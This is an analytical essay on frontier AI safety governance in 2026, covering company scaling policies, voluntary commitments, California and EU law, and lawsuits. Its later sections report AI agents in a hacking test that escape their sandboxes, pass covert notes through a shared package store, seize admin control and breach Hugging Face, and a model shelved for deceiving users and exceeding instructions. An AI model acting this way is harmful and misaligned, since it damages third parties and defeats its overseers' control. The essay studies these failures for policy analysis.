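Suppose a developer worries that its model could help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. It writes that level of ability into its framework as a *capability threshold*. Before releasing a new model, staff test how close it comes to the threshold. If the model may have crossed it, the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as a second AI system that blocks dangerous answers and tighter protection of the model's weights. A senior executive then decides whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model.

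Anthropic (2026) called these "if-then" commitments when it explained the latest rewrite of its policy. The company first turned on the safeguards for biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, and says the policy led its engineers to build better filters than they otherwise would have. That is the company's own judgement, but it is plausible, since the filters had to work before a product could launch.

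### One threshold in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. If models do most of the work of building their successors, AI abilities could grow faster than anyone can check them.

A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if Anthropic sees, or expects, AI progress at double its previous rate, plausibly because of automation and with further acceleration likely. If models normally improve as much in a year as they would from a ninefold increase in computing power, making two years' progress in one would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (nine times nine).

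Nobody can directly observe how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help. Anthropic changed its definition of the threshold in April and again in July, when it decided that steady overall progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI tools. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to:

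- run experimental projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers;
- log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models;
- test its models' *alignment*, meaning whether they act as their developers and users intend;
- find weaknesses in its own safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish reports on all this, with outside review.

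Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry, under which each developer would make a strong case that neither its own chief executive nor even a team backed by a major government could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The decision needs approval from the board and the trust only if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the danger anyway. At least 200 employees see the full risk report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

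Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, counts an organisation as accountable only if outsiders can see what it does, make it justify itself and impose consequences. Anthropic's policy provides much of this visibility and some of the justification, but gives outsiders no power to stop a model.

Anthropic published a report on its models' risks in August 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of that report and other confidential data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

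Five days later, in a filing for its stock-market launch, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on the models Anthropic expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about a trend. But this means a company can pass one of its most serious thresholds without any test result that outsiders could have cited, and the policy did not then require it to stop.

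### The Seoul promise and the graders

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Four more companies made the same commitments later.

METR counted 12 published frameworks by March 2025, so eight of the 20 companies were late or never published one. One of the 12, from Elon Musk's xAI, was only a draft. xAI gave itself three months to finish it and took about six.

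Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise did not cause those. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs on the day the Paris summit opened or in the eight days before it. The deadline probably made them act sooner, and this timing is better evidence of an effect than the 2023 White House scores.

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index:

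| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

The grades rose, but in December 2025 no company scored higher than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans. The institute is not a neutral sponsor, because it favours binding rules, but the panel sets the grades.

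The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. The researchers had changed the questions and the list of companies by then, which may explain some of the fall. Even so, publishing a safety framework did not make companies open about everything else.

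### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

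One of the reasons Anthropic gave was that its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that a novice could make a weapon. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such trials finished, more powerful models were available.

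Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But uncertain results were a weak argument for action, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet achieve its highest level of security for model weights, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its later safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

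The last reason was competition. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and those who paused will lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an interview in which an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

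The first reasons are fairly strong. A company can't reliably obey a limit it can't measure, whatever its rivals do. Competition is a less convincing reason for dropping the promise, because Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made it. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. It therefore withdrew the promise before finding out what harm keeping it would cause.

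Some people had relied on the old wording. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that the company was giving up on hard commitments but preferred that it do so openly rather than break them quietly later.

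Anthropic retained two conditional promises. If it clearly leads the field in automating AI research, it will delay its models until it can make a strong case that they are safe. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it will match their precautions and delay its models until it has done so. It admits that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell whether either condition holds.

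Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, using an automated system. This is progress on a useful safeguard, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

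Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If several developers adopt the same clause, one careless release could lead them all to relax their requirements.

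### Why a careful company is tempted to cheat

A simple game shows the problem both companies describe. Two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. The numbers combine profit and safety, as each company values them.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

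If B is careful, A gets 8 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 3 by going fast and 2 by being careful. Going fast is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both were careful.

Now suppose A and B promise each other to be careful. If B keeps its promise, A gets 6 by keeping its own and 8 by breaking it. Let *q* be the chance that someone catches A cheating, and *F* the penalty A then faces. Cheating gives A 8 − *qF* on average, so A does better by cheating if *qF* is less than 2.

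A penalty above 2.5 is enough when the chance of detection is 80 percent, but at 10 percent it has to be above 20, far more than anything else at stake in the game. Companies can easily see whether a rival has released a model but not whether it skipped a week of testing, so a promise about testing needs a much larger penalty or an auditor with good access.

The penalty can be retaliation instead of a fine. If the developers play again and B responds to cheating by going fast, both get 3 in the next round, so A loses 3. One round of retaliation deters A only if the chance of detection is above two thirds. It may not deter A at all if the first round gives A a lead that B can never close.

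An effective penalty would raise both developers' payoffs from 3 to 6. A company can therefore sincerely want a law that binds every developer, even if it refuses to accept the same limits alone.

### A model in which promises work

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which pairs of developers repeatedly choose safe or unsafe work until at least one wins a large prize. Safe work is slower and costs more, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over time, developers copy the strategies that have earned the most.

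The outcome depends on the chance of disaster and on *s*, the speed of unsafe work relative to safe work. In the main example *s* is 1.5:

| Chance of disaster | Best for the developers as a group | What they do without an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% (1 − 1/*s*) | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Mostly unsafe work |
| Above 78% (1 − 1/(3*s*)) | Safe work | Safe work |

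The first boundary is a one-third risk, where the extra speed exactly offsets the danger. Two unsafe developers progress 1.5 times as fast but keep the prize only two thirds of the time, and 1.5 times two thirds is 1.

Punishing all unsafe work can help in the middle range, but below 33 percent it also discourages risks that are worth taking. Han and colleagues instead let each pair of developers agree to work safely. Developers aren't punished for refusing, but if one agrees and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers sign the agreement, keep it, punish cheats, and work unsafely against anyone who won't sign, so refusing to sign brings no advantage. However, if punishing harms the punisher too much relative to the cheat, some developers sign and cheat.

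This supports voluntary commitments only in a limited sense. Companies are free to sign, but those that do can be punished for breaking their commitments. Han and colleagues suggest enforcing the commitments through legal contracts. With the White House accord and the companies' own frameworks, both signing up and complying are voluntary, except where laws in places such as California now require companies to follow what they publish.

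The model also assumes that developers can see when a partner cheats. To detect cheating among frontier developers, an outside evaluator would need something like METR's access at Anthropic, but at every company, and the freedom to tell the other companies what it found. Someone would also have to be able to slow the cheating developer, perhaps by cutting off its chip supply, which no rival developer can do alone.

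The model's most questionable assumption is that in a disaster the unsafe developer loses its winnings but the public is unharmed. If a disaster could also kill people outside the race, unsafe work would stop being worthwhile for society at a risk far below 33 percent. The warning about over-regulation therefore applies well to a race to build a better shopping assistant, but poorly to AI systems that could help someone make a biological weapon.

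Anthropic's new policy looks more like the successful strategy in the model than its old one did, because it commits the company to matching rivals that are demonstrably careful. But it includes no way to punish rivals that are not.

### Two companies that held back

The game predicts that developers will go fast, but in late 2026 two of them voluntarily slowed down. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company had expected the model to be much better at working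 without human help.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer's own standards can stop it from releasing a finished product. OpenAI gave up a release in a fast-moving market without being ordered to by a regulator. But it gave up less than it seems, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and still had a new model to sell. It then released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers also don't want an assistant that lies to them and exceeds its instructions, so safety was in OpenAI's own interest, just as preventing accidents, but not pollution, was in the chemical companies' interest. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, so the public might not have known the reason without the press.

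Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks substantial in a race where the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

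Anthropic backed the delay by reassigning staff, which is a much larger commitment for a developer than a statement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

Amodei explains such choices by arguing that safety can help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. In the game above, a reputation for care worth more than 2 would make being careful the better choice whatever the rival did. But a reputation attracts recruits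 partly because other companies lack it. If every developer seems equally careful, none stands out, and each can again gain by secretly cutting corners.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors value caution, because rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough at the company had spread over the same weekend.

The threat of regulation may also have influenced both companies. OpenAI shelved its model the day before it signed the White House accord. By the time Anthropic acted, protesters had gathered outside its offices and calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington.

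Amodei doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough. He rejects a complete halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but he wants a law to limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. Nolan reports that Amodei proposes making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will experiment with this on its own for 14 days.

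## What changed when California and the European Union made safety duties law

Since August 2025 the European Union has placed legal duties on developers of the largest general-purpose AI models. Since January 2026 California has required the biggest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Most of those companies already had a framework, so the two laws are a fairly direct test of what legal force adds to a voluntary practice, although neither has been in effect for long.

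### What California requires

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), grew out of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 was written to put their recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047.

The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to those whose annual revenue, counting affiliates, is above $500 million. Such a company must:

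- publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about the results and how it protects its model weights, and then follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising the risk tests and how far outside evaluators took part;
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months;
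- give employees an anonymous way to raise safety concerns.

California's law also requires developers to report certain serious incidents. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed in a specified way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

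The main change from a voluntary regime is that a developer must now follow its framework. Suppose a developer writes that it will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and then releases one untested. Before 2026 it would have faced criticism, but now California's attorney general can sue. If the developer had promised only to "consider" such tests, it could legally skip them.

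SB 53 also bars companies from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this protection to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem would have to rely on older, more general laws.

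The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in every 26 minutes. The LessWrong post *Simple summary of AI safety laws* points out that the law does not define a violation precisely, so the attorney general could try to count each missed requirement or each model separately. Even so, a company determined to ignore its framework could probably afford the fines.

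### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act covers much more than SB 53. It regulates businesses that use AI as well as those that build it, according to IAPP's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, and its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them to find dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

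The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns those general duties into specific steps. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a framework covering at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people. It decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept. For each model, it then sends the European Commission a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

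| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|
| Computing operations used in training | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
| Who receives the model report | The public | The Commission; the public may get a summary |
| Outside evaluators | The developer discloses how far it used them | The code calls for them, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

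The maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. This makes the Commission the closest equivalent in frontier AI to the NRC, which can close a nuclear plant. However, a developer does not need a licence from the Commission before it starts selling a model.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta still has to obey the Act. Signatories can point to the code to show that they comply, while Meta must persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

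### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that an earlier version prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final version dropped that ban and resembles SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists several remaining differences between the California and New York laws. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register with the state, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million, but the act lacks California's whistleblower protections. New York regulators can write detailed rules under the act, whereas California's agencies can only recommend that legislators update the definitions in SB 53. If companies' frameworks turn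 out to be too vague, New York may therefore be able to demand more detail without passing another law.

Illinois added audits, so its law goes further than California's or New York's in checking compliance. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three laws look deliberately coordinated, with disclosure in California, an oversight office in New York and auditing in Illinois.

California has since moved towards audits too, but doesn't require them. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, the enacted version of SB 813 has the state approve independent auditors, whom developers can choose to hire. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the court can consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on making independent checks compulsory.

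### What developers did before and after

The table covers the three practices the laws were most likely to change. "Before" means before 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties on these models began to apply.

| Developer | Framework published | Safety report with a new model | Outside testing disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before (September 2023) | Before and after | Before and after |
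| OpenAI | Before (December 2023) | Before, though not for GPT-4.1; after, with GPT-5 | Before and after |
| Google DeepMind | Before (May 2024) | Before, but weeks late for Gemini 2.5 Pro; after, on time for Gemini 3 Pro | Before and after |
| xAI | Draft before (February 2025), final version after (August 2025) | Before, none with Grok 4; after, with Grok 4.1 | None with Grok 4 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already doing all three things, though not always reliably. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also had frameworks by February 2025. So the existence of these documents is very little evidence of what the laws changed.

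Google's example is less clear. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and drew criticism for publishing the model's first safety report about three weeks later. That November, it published the Gemini 3 Pro report on the day it released the model. By then Google had signed the EU code, which expects a developer to have its safety case ready when it releases a model. Google may also have wanted to avoid another embarrassment.

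xAI changed the most. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. It signed the EU code's safety chapter at the end of that month. On 20 August, 18 days after the EU duties began, it published both its final framework and a report on Grok 4. The timing fits a legal cause, but the law gave models already on sale until August 2027 to comply, so Grok 4's report was not yet due. The framework was also months late under the promise xAI had made in Seoul. SB 53 can't explain either document, because Newsom did not sign it until late September.

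Companies may also have acted early because they saw the laws coming. The EU had enacted the AI Act by August 2024, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 the same month. Every company that published a framework in early 2025 knew binding duties were likely. Comparing dates can't separate the effect of this threat of regulation from the effect of the Seoul promise.

The clearest changes are in what companies send to governments. The laws introduced required regular summaries for California's Office of Emergency Services and model reports for the European Commission. These cover the risks from models used inside the company, which companies had disclosed only patchily. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that annual updates and quarterly summaries create a continuous "feedback loop" in place of a single check. That depends on someone at the agency reading the summaries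 and asking questions, and the public cannot see whether this happens.

In December 2025, Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anthropic is legally required to follow the compliance framework but not the scaling policy, so the law did not prevent it from dropping the pledge in its scaling policy two months later.

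The largest improvement in outside testing during 2026 came when Anthropic and OpenAI decided to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, which went well beyond what SB 53 requires. The decision followed the summer's AI failures, and they are a more likely cause than a law that had been in force since January.

### A dispute over OpenAI's framework

The first public test of the duty to follow a framework came within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having "High" cyberattack ability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving and that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not putting them in place.

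OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model had both high cyberattack ability and the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not think this model had the second ability. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

Both sides were arguing about a sentence OpenAI had written. A court might well interpret an unclear promise against the company that drafted it, but only the attorney general can bring the case, and the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation. For a company's lawyers, the easiest response to such a dispute is to make the next framework vaguer. The law still had one benefit in this episode, because OpenAI had to defend its reading in public as a matter of legal compliance, and critics could hold it to a written text.

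### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing of AI agents. The suit followed a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta based his two claims on state laws other than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

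In July, agents from a leading AI developer attacked another company. California responded using consumer protection and nuisance law, probably because SB 53, the law on catastrophic AI risks it had spent two years on, did not cover the attack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules.

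The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missing signs that they had escaped, and breaking its own internal policies. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, and the state argues that this assurance was misleading. A company's voluntary statements about safety can therefore be used as evidence against it, even where no AI law applies.

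The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The attorney general's office served a subpoena on 30 September, and the state says it received mostly public material and redacted messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those cases. A court has yet to rule on the allegations, but the figure of 80 came from OpenAI under legal pressure, and its voluntary disclosures would not have revealed it.

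OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The objection to being singled out has some merit, since other developers disclosed similar escapes. A group of advocacy organisations has sued five AI companies, including OpenAI, under the same Unfair Competition Law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks only court orders, not money.

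The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, and it wants a court order to change them. The order matters most because a judge could require better monitoring or stronger isolation of tests, and could punish OpenAI for disobeying.

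Supporters of voluntary standards can fairly cite this case, because it suggests that general law already covers dangerous conduct by AI companies, without a special rule that might soon be out of date. But the state acted four months after the attack, and a judge with no background in AI may need years to decide what "adequate" monitoring means. Under a specific rule, OpenAI would have known beforehand what monitoring the law required.

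OpenAI seems to have partly reached the same conclusion. In August it asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or testing. Constantin notes that OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another party's security and expose that party's confidential information. An agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring might not count.

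### Enforcement in Europe

The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. During that year it could publish guidance and talk to companies, but a developer that failed to meet its duties faced little immediate risk. The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself and fine a company that supplies false information.

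Four months is too short for the Commission to investigate a developer, hear its defence and impose a large fine, so these powers are still largely untested. The agenda of a September meeting of national AI regulators included enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, takes this as a sign that the regulators were preparing cases, but an agenda is weak evidence of that.

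Some of what AI companies now request is already European law. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and for permission to coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, replied that Europe had made much of this law in August 2025, though this is truer of outside evaluators than of the antitrust permission.

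### What binding rules cost

There are few hard figures on what these laws cost frontier developers. If compliance took 50 full-time staff at $500,000 each, it would cost $25 million a year. That would be about 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 5 percent for one that has just reached SB 53's $500 million threshold, and the money could otherwise fund a good deal of safety research. The laws reduce the burden on smaller companies by exempting them from most duties, and companies that already write frameworks and model reports have less new work to do.

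A more serious complaint is that regulation keeps useful models out of Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes released models in Europe late or not at all. In 2023 Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU months after its US launch, because the Irish data protection regulator had raised concerns. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU the versions of its Llama 3.2 model that could interpret images, and blamed unpredictable European regulation.

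These delays hurt people and businesses in Europe, but both happened before the AI Act's duties on such models applied. A study covered in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) also points to privacy law as a cause. Britain's delays suggest the same, since Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act but kept a version of the EU's data protection rules. A fair test of the AI Act would compare delays before and after August 2025 and leave out products that privacy regulators had held up. Some delay may also serve a safety law's purpose, if the company uses the time to test.

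Critics in the United States worry about conflicting state laws. The American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten* calls them a "regulatory briar patch" of fear-based policies that could harm a young industry. The complaint has some force for AI laws in general, because states have passed many on different subjects, but it is weaker for frontier models. The GW Regulatory Studies Center finds that California, New York and Illinois share definitions and core obligations, so a developer could write one framework and adjust it for each state.

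The remaining differences matter. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that states and countries disagree on definitions and who is covered, and that such details have often blocked legislation. A single federal law would solve this. OpenAI's June proposal, which Khan (2026) analyses, calls for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the states' recent laws into a national one.

The proposed Great American AI Act would override many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers it the best federal plan yet for frontier AI safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so much state law. A company that mainly wants uniform rules could accept a strict national standard, so if it backs only a national law weaker than the state ones, uniformity is probably not its main concern.

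### Duties that let companies write their own test

The most damaging criticism comes from people who want stricter rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the danger. It adds that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own commitments over two years, and that no outside standard stopped them.

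SB 53 can also reward companies for promising less. A company that promises ten tests and completes nine has broken the law, while one that promises three and completes them all has obeyed it. The EU code is stronger here because the Commission can reject a developer's argument that its risks are acceptable, but the developer still proposes the limit on acceptable risk.

That leaves the race between developers largely unchanged. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores argues that a legal minimum would keep companies from cutting testing to match faster rivals. But under the final law, every company could publish a framework that calls for one month of testing and follow it perfectly. Even the ban in the earlier version, which Bores sponsored in the New York legislature, depended partly on the company's own tests, so a developer that tested badly would have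 been less likely to learn that it had to hold a model back.

The best reply is that legislators don't yet know what an adequate test is. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, supports compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, although the institute usually favours light regulation. Bailey agrees with advocates of voluntary standards that companies should choose their own methods, but he wants the law to hold companies to the methods they choose.

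*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), makes a similar case in more detail. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and the state checks their claims. Several of the report's writers and advisers have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the companies' reports.

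Singer and colleagues want California to go further, with more capable evaluators, fuller information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates AI research. California currently relies much more on trust than on verification. Its law requires developers to disclose publicly whether they used outside evaluators, but a developer can truthfully report that it used none.

The evidence will also be hard to use. Unlike the chemical plants that King and Lenox studied, frontier developers don't report in common units. Each describes its tests in its own words and uses different tasks and thresholds, so nobody can average the results or compare one year with the next. A regulator could ask every developer for the same few facts without prescribing how to make a model safe. These could include how many days outsiders had to test the final version, whether they could publish freely,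 and how many times the company changed or delayed a release because of what they found.

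## How AI failures are reported and investigated now

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were the intruders, and it told the public the next day.

Most of what the public knows about the break-in comes from companies that chose to publish it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, finds the same pattern in the year's other cases, which people learned about from AI companies, businesses that those companies' agents had breached, independent researchers and government testers. Several places already had reporting laws, but the cases did not become public through those laws.

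### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold, and the other was a very persistent research model it never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software to break into. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off virtual computer without direct internet access. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they could all fetch software packages from the same internal store.

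Agents found ways to leave each other notes in the store and to reach the internet through it. They then found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They used these and some previously unknown software flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and copy four private code repositories.

According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, its staff had seen parts of this behaviour for weeks:

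| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leaving notes and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled July's security incident did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to agents using the store to exchange messages and probe the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
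| 5 July | Agents had crashed the store and taken administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the store, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of the store's credentials | Staff stopped the tests |

The repair in early July closed the route the agents had used to reach the internet but did not change their tendency to look for one. About a day after the tests resumed, they got back online by another route. A warning failed to pass between teams at OpenAI, as one had failed to pass from one nuclear plant to another before Three Mile Island.

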